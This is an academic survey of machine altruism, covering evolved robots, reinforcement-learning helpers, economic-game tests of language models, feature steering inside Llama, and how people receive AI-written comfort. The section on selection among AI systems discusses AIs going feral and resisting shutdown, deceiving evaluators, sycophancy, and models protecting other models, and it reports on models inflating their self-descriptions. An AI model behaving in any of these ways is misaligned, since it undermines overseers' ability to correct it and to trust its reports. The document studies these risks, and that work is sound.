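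Hamilton's rule worked for the robots even though they violated two assumptions of its simple derivations, that each gene has a small effect and acts independently of the others. In one set of populations, 40 per cent of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in 59 per cent of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene.

In the experiment, a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared, whereas in nature help is often worth more, or less, when others help too. MIT Technology Review reports a complaint by Martin Nowak, a critic of inclusive fitness, that the study "tells us nothing" about whether the rule makes correct predictions for real organisms. He is right that a simulation can't show what a wasp gains by feeding her sister's young. But the researchers were testing whether a complicated link between genes and behaviour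 would make the rule fail, and for one such link it didn't.

### Altruism or a model of altruism

The experimenters decided how many points each choice was worth, but they did not build in a reward for helping relatives. Although the paper calls a robot's score its "inclusive fitness", the score included only the points that the robot kept or received from others, so a robot earned nothing when its relatives did well. Sharing spread because clones were in the same groups, so robots whose genomes led them to give points away also tended to receive them.

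The food is more obviously artificial. A robot doesn't eat, and the experimenters could have awarded the points for spinning on the spot, whereas an ant that dies outside its nest loses its life whether or not anyone is measuring. But sharing really did cause the computer to copy some robots' genomes less often. Similarly, a farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk decides which trait will count, but the breeding still produces real calves.

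If reproductive altruism can occur in anything that inherits its behaviour and leaves copies of itself, these robots were reproductive altruists. The evidence is in some ways better than for any animal, since the experimenters knew how much each gift reduced the giver's lifetime fitness, and the robots had no memory, so they could not return favours. If the term applies only to living organisms, the robots were a model of reproductive altruism. In either case they resemble the ant rather than the student who took the shocks, because a robot can share an item without any information about the robots that will benefit.

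### Rewarding another's reward

Helping can also arise through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn it reward. This changes the behaviour of a single agent, unlike simulated evolution, which selects among many fixed genomes. To train a helper, a designer can make its reward depend on how well another agent is doing, but must then define "doing well".

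In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) defines kindness as a motivation to maximise someone else's reward. A machine can't directly observe what a person finds rewarding, so Hewson has it assume that other people want what it wants. In a conversation, a language model would write its reply and then write the user's next message itself. It would swap the two names, work out what reward it would have received in the user's place, and learn from that.

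Hewson admits that the assumption is "far from the truth". Part of the model's own reward comes from human judgements of its answers, so by this measure a user is better off when raters would like her next message if an assistant had written it. A user who writes a curt "thanks" after her problem is solved might score lower than one who still has a problem but writes a long, polite message.

The method also considers only the person in the conversation, who may want help hurting somebody else. In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Hewson changes the goal to the total reward of every individual the model knows of, now and in the future, with later rewards counting for less. This is close to altruism that is universal in scope, since nobody's reward counts for more because of who they are. However, finding out what all these individuals want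 is harder than writing down the goal.

### Rewarding another's options

A helper might be useful without knowing what anyone wants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained helpers to increase the number of different situations that another agent, the "leader", could reach within a set number of steps. They reasoned that more options are useful for almost any goal. Writers on the dangers of AI use the same idea, known as instrumental convergence, to argue that machines with all sorts of goals may seek power for themselves.

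A simple count treats a situation that the leader will almost never reach like one that it reaches all the time. The researchers therefore also used entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each situation. If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four places, the entropy (using logarithms to base 2) is 2. If it has a 97 per cent chance of ending up in one place and a 1 per cent chance of each of the others, the entropy is only about 0.24.

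In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although they got no reward for the apple and had no information about what the leader wanted. In another test, the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader could reach it alone, but some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few options. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

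This mistake shows why having options isn't the same as being well off. A man trying to stop drinking may want a friend to pour away his whisky, which leaves him with fewer options but a better chance of quitting.

For more complicated tests, the researchers used a measure that took less computation, the entropy of the leader's next action. By this measure, a leader that knows exactly where it wants to go has very little choice, but the measure still worked well in practice. In a game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the leader's measured choice averaged 55 per cent of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 per cent with one that moved at random. Helpers trained to increase the leader's choice helped it collect about as many apples as partners that received the same reward as the leader did.

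In a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect the leader from its pursuers. They protected it better than helpers that received the leader's own reward, probably because captures are rare and so give little feedback, while the measure of the leader's choice gives feedback at every step.

### Whether helping survives a rising cost

Franzmeyer's helpers had almost nothing to lose, so we can't tell from their behaviour how much they would have given up to help. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) studied agents that had to give something up to help. They start from the example of a man who volunteers for a charity to impress his date. If he goes home as soon as the date leaves, we learn something about why he came. Likewise, someone who helps for a moral reason should be slower to stop as helping requires more sacrifice.

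Their simulation had a tall agent and a short one in a world of red and yellow fruit. The tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest either kind, but could not tell the colours apart. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit and could reach only the shrubs, where it succeeded in grasping a fruit on 30 per cent of its attempts. The researchers counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. They made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the red fruit and the yellow. The tall agent could eat nothing while crossing, so it missed more meals when the desert was wider.

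During training, the tall agent received a reward for eating, minus a penalty when its recent rewards exceeded the short agent's. The penalty was the difference times a multiplier the researchers chose. If the tall agent's recent total was 10 and the short agent's was 4, a multiplier of 0.75 gave a penalty of 4.5. The researchers trained three tall agents, with multipliers of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and then tested them on deserts of various widths, some wider than any in training.

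The agent with the largest multiplier consistently helped most as the desert grew, and the agent with the smallest stopped helping once there was a cost. The test therefore ranked the agents as their training would lead us to expect, which is a point in its favour. But an agent may also persist because it is inflexible and ignores costs of every kind. Mao and colleagues say a proper test must therefore include a morally neutral task, in which the agent should respond to rising costs in the normal way. They did not run that part, and they accept that they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition.

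Even with the neutral task, the test would measure a motive's strength more directly than its aim. A strong motive can be selfish, as when a prospector crosses a wide desert to find gold. The penalty depends on the gap between the two agents, and the tall agent could narrow it by eating less as well as by handing over fruit. An agent that cared about the short agent's welfare would have no reason to treat these as equally good.

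### An altruist or an agent with an unusual interest

Rewarding an agent for another's gain does not necessarily make it an egoist that pursues only its own reward. The reward only changes the agent's settings, and the agent need not want it or even represent it. Mao and colleagues' agents still helped in the tests, when rewards no longer changed their settings. Inferring a desire for reward from a history of reward resembles the mistake of inferring selfish motives from "selfish" genes.

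It doesn't follow that the agents aimed at anyone's good. Batson's method for separating motives suggests a test in which the agent can get the suspected benefit without helping. The fruit-picking agents could observe a running record of both agents' rewards. Suppose the tall agent could easily alter the record so that the gap between the rewards seemed to vanish. If it wanted the short agent to eat, it would keep carrying fruit across the desert, but if it wanted the recorded gap to be small, it would alter the record and stay where it was.

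With agents this simple, both descriptions may be too strong. An agent could get the same scores through a habit of dropping fruit near another agent that is reaching for it, without having any goal. The tall agent was behaviourally altruistic when it lost meals by helping, provided that losing meals is a real loss for something that doesn't need to eat. If we infer preferences from choices alone, it also showed preference altruism. Psychological altruism would require a goal of making another agent better off, whether or not a designer had put it there, and neither experiment examined the agents' internal workings for such a goal.

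### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

Waibel's robots evolved to share or not depending on conditions the experimenters chose. AI systems also change from one generation to the next as companies copy some designs and drop others, but no single experimenter sets the conditions for all of them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process will tend to produce selfish systems.

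Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Hendrycks imagines companies giving their systems different rules. A system told "don't break the law" has fewer ways to make money than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". If the second earns more, rivals will copy it. Careful developers may build altruistic systems, but less scrupulous competitors will displace them.

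Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature won't protect people from machines. Machines will have a reason to return our favours only as long as we have something to offer them. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar systems rather than people, who don't share their code. Group selection would favour teams made up only of machines once human members slowed teams down. Moral reasoning would protect us only if there were moral truths that reason could discover, those truths were good for human beings, and machines that knew them acted on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet on all three.

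He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. An AI system that does someone's job and leaves her unemployed may be selfish in this sense. But he also writes that selfish systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about motives. A system that spread at our expense might still be trying to help the people who used it.

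### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, since they apply equally to wild wolves and kennel-bred spaniels. Dog breeders have long favoured gentle, obedient animals and killed or refused to breed from the ones that bit people. This severe selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Fighting dogs became vicious because their breeders selected for viciousness.

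On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army might breed weapons. Designers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, whereas evolution in the wild is blind and works mostly through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

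Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft, and that its makers understand how it works less well than aircraft makers understand their planes. They answer that breeders tamed animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

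They agree with Hendrycks only conditionally. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power, the systems would have "gone feral", and selection could favour those best at surviving and resisting shutdown. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry distinguishes this danger from the argument that a machine with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, which does not depend on natural selection and which he finds more doubtful.

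The breeding comparison is weakened by the fact that people can select only for what they can see, as Darwin noted in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote. A breeder can tell whether a dog bites, but a company that rates an AI system by talking to it may be unable to tell whether its advice is good or only sounds good. Boudry and Friederich discuss a related worry, that a selfish system might hide its aims, and reply that the worry assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. But deceptive behaviour can spread without any hidden aim if evaluators keep choosing systems whose errors they fail to notice.

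In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which successors receive computing power. If deceiving the evaluators raises a system's success above what its real ability would produce, selection for success favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tasks instead of human judgement. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out communication between AI systems, for example, but it shows that human control over which systems reproduce isn't enough to make the results match what people want.

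At present, selection of this kind may matter less than training. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most important pressure on today's most powerful systems is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's settings to improve its score on a training objective. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and argues that AI systems, selected for being useful, will tend to be submissive or sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. It warns that people with unrealistic beliefs could become more extreme because the machine agrees with them. A sycophantic machine isn't obviously selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but it isn't aiming at the user's good either.

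Boudry and Friederich seem to be right that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough for selection to make AI systems selfish. Hendrycks's worry is strongest where people can't see what they are selecting or no longer do the selecting. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which a mixed outcome is also possible. Selection can favour AI systems that combine behaviour that benefits humans with behaviour that serves themselves, because the combination grows faster in the long run than either alone.

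Helpfulness that people breed into AI systems would not be reproductive altruism. If a company makes more copies of a model because customers find it useful, helping increases the model's "offspring", much as a cleaner fish benefits from serving the large fish that spares it. A system that reproduced outside human control would be a reproductive altruist if it helped people with computing power it could have used to copy itself. Selection would then work against its helpfulness, unless the benefits came back to systems like it.

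## Tests of language models: what they give and what drives the choice

Researchers can already give today's language models the same tests of generosity that economists give people. Many have used the dictator game because a model can play it by writing a single number, though that number is hard to interpret. People who play the game give away about 28 per cent on average.

### An early experiment with real tokens

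In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tested four OpenAI models, from the small text-ada-001 to the much larger text-davinci-003. They wanted the stakes to be real. OpenAI charged by the token, so the researchers offered to buy between 10 and 1,000 tokens of a model's services and let the model decide how many.

Johnson and Obradovich first tested whether each model would take as much as it could for itself when there was nobody to share with, because a model that writes numbers at random will sometimes appear to share. In one version the model chose how many tokens to accept, and in the other it chose how many to refuse. Taking the most meant writing the largest number in the first version and zero in the second, so a model couldn't succeed at both by repeating the largest number in the prompt. Text-davinci-003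 took the maximum in 92 per cent of its decisions, while each of the other three models did so in fewer than one in five.

In the dictator game, each model could share its tokens with another of the four models, the experimenter or a charity. The three smaller models typically gave 1 per cent or less, and their most common gift was a single token, however many they had. Text-davinci-003 gave a median of 32 to 36 per cent to other models, 22 per cent to the experimenter and 24 per cent to the charity.

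Johnson and Obradovich remark that this favouritism towards other models is reminiscent of altruism towards kin. But the recipients differed in more than kinship. Another model would have used the tokens as tokens, whereas the experimenter and the charity would have received their value in money, and the experimenter announced that he would keep it. Any of these details could have changed the answer. (In some later experiments, models have acted unasked to protect other models.)

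It's also unclear what text-davinci-003 stood to gain by keeping its tokens. The researchers would have paid OpenAI, so the company, if anyone, lost income when the model gave to charity. The model would have processed more text, but that would not have changed its internal settings, and we have no reason to think that processing text is good for it.

The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 under a new title, *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*. The new title replaces the "behavior" of "an artificially intelligent agent" with the "completions" of "early language models". A completion is the text that a model adds to a prompt. The new title also describes the altruism as simulated, whereas the first claimed only that the behaviour was "consistent with" altruism.

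The change of title affects the meaning as well as the tone. Some things, such as calculation, are still real when simulated, while others, such as Searle's rainstorm, are not. Behavioural altruism requires the helper to lose something, and a simulated loss is not real. The later title therefore fits the experiment better, at least in the behavioural sense of "altruism".

### Equal splits that small changes can move

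Newer models tend to give more than text-davinci-003 did, and more than people do. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models from different companies to divide $10 with another participant. They wrote the request in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit (various currencies, litres of water, kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's message.

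Most of the models usually split the sum equally, whatever the researchers changed. When the split was unequal, they tended to give away more than half. Qwen 2.5 was the exception and was more likely to keep the larger share.

DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely strayed far from an equal split, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both names mean the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. A long system prompt that DeepSeek had written for its own assistant made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini more generous.

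If someone cares how much a stranger receives, abbreviating the currency shouldn't change how much they give. Preference altruism requires a reasonably steady preference, and Gemini's answers don't show one. DeepSeek's and Claude's answers are steady enough, but a model following a rule of always writing half the total would give the same answers.

Cook and colleagues found larger shifts when they changed the role that a model played. In their version of the game, the other player could reject an offer, but the first player would then keep everything, so a selfish player had no reason to fear rejection. Some prompts made the model the first player, and described the game in either the first or the third person. Others asked it to advise the first player. Here are the approximate shares that four of the models offered, according to the researchers' estimates:

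| Model | As an adviser | As a player, first person | As a player, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |

The difference between advising and playing makes some sense, because an adviser is supposed to serve the client, and the client does best by keeping the money. Two of these models also gave far more when the prompt described their own role in the third person than in the first person, which is much harder to explain as a preference. Gemma 3 offered nothing in any role.

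Cook and colleagues fitted the offers to a standard economic formula for someone who dislikes inequality. If a player gives away a share *p* of the money, the outcome has this value for that player:

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is what the player keeps. The α term penalizes having more than the other player, and the β term penalizes having less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α, and an equal split is worth 0.5. A player with an α above 0.5 therefore does best to split equally, and one with a lower α to keep everything. The estimated α was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for most of the models, but only about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people typically do.

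But a player can dislike inequality without caring about the other person. Suppose two players split $100 equally, and the second then finds another $50 in the street. An altruist would be pleased for her, but the formula counts the first player as worse off because he now has less than she does. So even if the formula fits a model's choices perfectly, those choices may reflect a preference for equal amounts rather than concern for the recipient.

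Some of the models may also have recognised the game. When the researchers asked for reasons, Phi 4's answer mentioned game theory findings about which offers people commonly accept. Gemma 3's answer was that the other player would probably take something rather than nothing. That reasoning makes sense in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but the first player in this game faced no such risk. Both answers seem to draw on published experiments, and Gemma 3's seems to draw on the wrong one. People who give half of $10 to a stranger usually haven't read that research, so their giving is less likely to be copied from it.

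People usually offer more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, than in the dictator game. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* found that this older model recommended the opposite, giving an average of 6.44 in the dictator game and 4.13 in the ultimatum game. Fear of rejection therefore can't explain the generous advice, but the advice doesn't resemble human generosity either.

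If a model gives because it recognises a test of fairness, it should give less when the test is harder to recognise. Cook and colleagues report that the models became more self-interested when a prompt hid the social context, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange. List's players gave less when they could also take. In both cases, the setting seems to affect giving by changing what looks appropriate. But List's players still knew that another person's money was at stake. A model that gives less because it no longer recognises a recipient hasn't shown indifference to one, so we can't tell from Cook and colleagues' result alone how much the recipient mattered.

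Cook and colleagues found that instructing a model to imagine being a particular person had less influence than reframing the task. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma found that giving models a human identity did not consistently make them behave like people in the dictator game.

### What models claim about themselves

Researchers can ask a model how generous it is, as psychologists often ask people. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models a questionnaire about their altruism, a word-sorting task and 17 hypothetical choices, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move.

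The models' ratings of their own altruism averaged 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is 77.5 per cent of the way up. They chose the option that favoured someone else 65.6 per cent of the time, ranging from 48 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating was more than five percentage points higher than the rate of altruistic choices. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, with a self-rating of 89 per cent and an altruistic choice rate of 56 per cent. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap" but makes clear that the term describes a mismatch in outputs, not a belief or intention.

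The two percentages measure slightly different things. Someone who rates her altruism at 5.65 out of 7 is not predicting that she will put others first in 77.5 per cent of hard choices. Choosing easier or harder situations could also change the gap between the percentages.

The models were also advising a friend rather than choosing for themselves. Andric adopted this format and removed a middle option after every model chose that option every time in a pilot study. In one situation, a stranger is drowning and the friend can either swim out or wait for help. A model that recommends waiting scores as selfish, although it may be trying to keep the friend alive. Andric acknowledges that recommending altruism is different from practising it.

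In the word-sorting task, the models assigned words such as "generous" and "greedy" to either self-interest or other-interest. All 24 scored well above zero, with an average of 0.87 out of 1. But the words included "selfless", "altruistic" and "selfish", so a model could do well just by knowing what they mean. Unsurprisingly, the scores did not predict the models' choices. Self-ratings may predict those choices slightly (the correlation was 0.36), but with only 24 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66.

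This is still a good reason not to judge a model by how it describes itself. Training rewards answers that people like, and people like to hear that an assistant is kind. Cook and colleagues mention evidence that GPT-4 describes itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implies that someone may be judging it. With a model, we lack the independent reasons Batson had for taking his participants' reports of tenderness seriously, and its training would have encouraged such reports anyway.

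### Reasoning models and cooperation

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado tested whether this also makes them more cooperative. They first had GPT-4o play the public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and prompted it to reason step by step or to reflect on its answer. They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment.

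The reasoning models consistently cooperated less, and they were less willing to enforce norms. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. According to PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior*, the tests covered models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies.

Li and Shirado compare this with the theory that people's quick, intuitive decisions tend to be cooperative and their slower, calculated ones more self-interested. The resemblance may be superficial. A person who contributes without thinking may have a habit of kindness that calculation overrides, whereas a model that answers at once may be repeating the most common answer in its training. In a single round of the public goods game, the answer in economics textbooks is to contribute nothing. A model that works through the payoffs is more likely to reach that answer, just as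 it is more likely to get a sum right, and this needn't mean that it values its own payoff more.

If so, the result of reasoning should depend on how the model interprets the task. Several reasoning models behaved very generously in a simulated city, which gives this idea some support.

### A city of 225 agents

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 copies of a model in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents. In each round, every agent could stay or move to another block. An agent's satisfaction depended only on ρ, the proportion of places taken in its block. Satisfaction was 2ρ up to half full and 1.5 − ρ beyond that, so it peaked at 1 when the block was half full. Total satisfaction across the city was therefore highest with 25 residents in every block.

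An agent can gain from a move that makes the city worse off. Suppose it lives in a block with 20 residents, where satisfaction is 0.8, and moves to one with 29. The new block then has 30 residents and a satisfaction of 0.9, so the agent gains 0.1. But each of the 19 residents it left behind loses 0.04, and each of the 29 it joined loses 0.02, so the city as a whole loses 1.24. An agent that made the reverse move would lose 0.1, and the city would gain 1.24.

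About 55 per cent of the moves by OpenAI's o3-mini were selfish, meaning that they left the city worse off without making the agent worse off. None of its moves benefited the city without also benefiting the agent. By contrast, about 54 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves and 52 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's helped the city without benefiting the agent. The cities run by Gemini and DeepSeek reached the best possible arrangement, while those run by o3-mini and o1-mini stopped at about 86 per cent of the maximum satisfaction.

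The researchers then added a public message board where agents could post and "like" anonymous messages. The board raised the share of altruistic moves by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from zero to 23 per cent, but its share of selfish moves also rose, from zero to 15 per cent. For o1-mini, the altruistic share rose from 0.3 to only 2.7 per cent, though its city became noticeably better balanced. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the altruistic share fell from 31 to 6 per cent.

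Li and colleagues conclude that some models are "Altruistic Optimizers" with an inherent tendency to put the group first, while others are "Adaptive Egoists" that respond to social norms. "Inherent" is probably too strong. The instructions told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and that of the whole city, so a model that raised the total may have just been solving the problem it was given. Some of the percentages may also rest on few moves, since 7 out of 13 would give Gemini's figure of 53.8 per cent.

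DeepSeek-R1 almost always kept everything in Polachek, Romano and Tonguc's dictator game, but in the city experiment it often gave up its own satisfaction for the group's. One explanation is that it pursues whatever goal it infers from the task. That goal may have been winning money in the game, where it had a payoff of its own, while the city instructions included everyone's satisfaction. If so, it would be wrong to call DeepSeek-R1 either an egoist or an altruist. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

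### Looking inside one model

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred something about a model from its answers. They can seldom do much better with people, but they can record everything that happens inside a language model while it answers, change part of it and see what difference that makes. Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer, Meta, has published its internal settings.

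The researchers first needed two situations that differed in generosity and little else. When the prompt called the model simply "a decision maker", it gave away 46.4 per cent of $100 on average. Calling it "a selfish decision maker" cut this by more than half, to 22.1 per cent. Calling it "a generous decision maker" raised it only to 49.1 per cent, because the model already gave nearly half. They calculated these averages from the probabilities that the model assigned to different amounts, so they did not have to ask it many times.

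Zhang and colleagues then examined what the two words changed inside the model. As Llama processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. These lists are very hard to interpret because each number helps represent many different things. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few patterns from a very large stock. The patterns are called "features", and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

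For each layer, the researchers subtracted the list for "selfish" from the list for "generous" and measured how strongly each feature lined up with the difference. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts that, for example, changed the sum of money or used "prosocial" and "egoistic" instead. They kept only features that stood out in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way, and chose the strongest 2,048 out of more than eight million.

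A feature might differ between the two situations without affecting how much the model gives. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the "selfish" prompt with the chosen features set to the levels they had recorded under "generous", and the model gave more. The opposite swap made it give less.

Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning than on simple judgements. Swapping these alone under the "generous" prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of randomly picked unclassified features. This is good evidence that the first group helps to cause the giving.

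Finally, the researchers amplified the difference without mentioning generosity at all. They combined the differences in the features' activity into a direction *f* for each layer and added some multiple of it to the layer's list *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *kf*

With the neutral prompt, a positive *k* moved the model towards an equal split and a negative *k* moved it towards giving nothing. Larger values had stronger effects.

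The same directions also affected giving in games that the researchers had not used to find them. In the trust game, an investor can send money to another player, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. Llama sent 16.4 per cent of its money without any intervention, 43.2 per cent when *k* was 1, and 2.8 per cent when *k* was −1. Contributions in the public goods game rose and fell in the same way. The effect is therefore not specific to one wording of the dictator game.

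### Whether a feature that causes giving is a motive

To a functionalist, who defines a desire by what it causes and how it works with beliefs, these experiments are more relevant than generous answers, however many there are. They show that features inside the model make it give and also change how it behaves in several other games. But a desire for another person's good has to be sensitive to what is good for that person, and there are reasons to doubt that these features are sensitive to this.

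One reason comes from the ultimatum game, where a positive *k* raised the smallest offer Llama would accept as the second player. Someone who wanted equal shares might set a higher minimum, but an altruist would have no reason to, because rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. The features therefore seem more closely connected with fairness, or with amounts near the middle of the range, than with concern for the other player. Sending more in the trust game isn't clear evidence of concern either, since an investor may send money in the hope of getting more back.

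Zhang and colleagues also looked at which words each feature made the model more likely to write. Of the features they could connect with a strategy, they classified about two-thirds as self-interested and one-third as fair. But they classified features by matching keywords, and one match among the ten words a feature promoted most strongly was enough. The keywords for self-interest included "zero", "low" and "small", and those for fairness included "half", "middle" and "50", so a feature related only to the number zero would count as self-interested.

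The researchers applied the same intervention to three arithmetic puzzles to check whether it changed numbers in general. The answers hardly changed, so the intervention doesn't push every number up or down. But the puzzle answers may have been harder to change because each puzzle has a correct answer, unlike the dictator game.

They tentatively suggest that the model's giving may have more to do with avoiding something like guilt than with seeking satisfaction, because about 90 per cent of the features they could connect with a feeling were negative. Batson took guilt seriously as a rival explanation to altruism in people, but the evidence for it here is thin. The list of negative words included "sorry", "refuse" and "decline", which assistants often write when they turn down a request. Intervening on features associated with feelings also had little effect on how much the model gave.

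Another possibility is that the features represent the character the model is playing, since the researchers found them by comparing a prompt that made it a generous character with one that made it a selfish character. When a novelist writes about a miser, her idea of him leads her to write mean words, and changing that idea would change the words. This would tell us how she writes a miser but not whether she is one. The features still influence the model when no prompt assigns a character, but the intervention itself may be assigning one.

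An experiment could tell us more if the prompt added that the other player's bank would charge her a $200 penalty if she received any money. An agent that wanted her to do well would then give her nothing, while an agent with a habit of sharing would still send her half. If amplifying the features made the model keep the money in this case and give it away in the ordinary one, the features would be working much more like a desire for her to do well.

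Even then, the result would apply to one small model from 2024. Larger and newer models may produce their answers differently, and outside researchers can use this method only where a company has published a model's internal settings. The study's main contribution is to show that researchers can intervene in a model to test a claim about what drives its giving, which no questionnaire allows.

### Giving without losing anything

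The main weakness of nearly all these experiments is that the model loses nothing when it gives, because the $100 is imaginary and the model has no money of its own. People who divide imaginary money also lose nothing, but they have paid rent and bought presents, which a language model has only read about. Their answers are therefore some evidence of what they would do with real money.

Because the player loses nothing real, its giving can't be behavioural altruism, though it could still be psychological altruism, which needs no sacrifice. But experimenters often learn about a motive by making it harder to act on, as Batson's group did when it raised the strength of the shocks. They can't do that with money that has no value to the player, however large the imaginary sum.

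If anything, generosity may be the easier answer for a language model, because developers train it towards answers that people approve of, and people approve of sharing. A person in the dictator game has to weigh the other player's gain against her own, while a model may have nothing to weigh against the answer its training favours. So when a model gives away half, we may learn less about how it would act if giving meant a loss to it than we learn about a person who gives away a tenth.

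Models that act on someone's behalf can handle real money, but the money belongs to their user. If an assistant negotiating the price of a car offers the seller an extra $500, its user makes the sacrifice. Tests with real money would therefore be useful for learning how an assistant weighs one person's interests against another's, but they wouldn't test self-sacrifice.

Researchers could come closer by giving a model something it needs for a task. Suppose two models each have a program to write and a limited number of tokens, and one can transfer some of its tokens to the other. The experimenter could vary how much the gift reduces the giver's chance of finishing, as Mao and colleagues did by widening the desert their fruit-picking agent had to cross. Johnson and Obradovich's tokens were real, but their models had no use for them. Here the giver would need its tokens, and if it ran out and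 failed, the experimenter could measure how much the gift had affected its work. That would be a loss *to the model* only if finishing the program matters to it.

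## Studies of recipients and observers: whether help from a machine means the same to people

A woman who wins her medical appeal gets her treatment whether a neighbour or an AI assistant wrote the letter. But the neighbour's help also shows her that someone nearby thought her trouble was worth an evening, which the assistant's help may not. The meaning of an act, in this sense, is what it conveys to the person it helps, and psychologists can study it by asking people how they feel about help they have received.

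Most of the experiments involve comfort and advice. Comfort is a good test because a sympathetic message does little for someone who doesn't feel it was meant for them.

### The same words from a person or a machine

People who prefer a friend's message to a chatbot's may just prefer the way the friend writes. To separate the wording from its source, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (*AI can help people feel heard*, 2024) varied a reply's real author and its stated author independently. Participants described a complicated situation they were facing. Microsoft's Bing Chat replied to about half of them, and other participants replied to the rest at a similar length. Each person then read the reply with a label, which could be false, that named either Bing Chat or another participant as its author.

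The 456 people who finished the study rated the replies they received from 1 to 7. Six questions measured "feeling heard", which included feeling understood, accepted and cared for. Others asked how accurately the reply captured what the participant had said and how connected the participant felt to the responder. The Korean statistics course *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Practice in experiments and statistical analysis") reanalyses the study's public data. AI-written replies scored 5.74 for feeling heard, against 5.17 for human-written ones. But replies labelled as AI-written scored 5.13, against 5.81 for those labelled as human-written.

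The label's effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. At that size, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher score about 64 times in 100.

The label made about the same difference whoever had really written the reply, so we can add the two effects to estimate how an honestly labelled AI reply compares with an honestly labelled human one:

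| | Effect of AI authorship | Effect of AI label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
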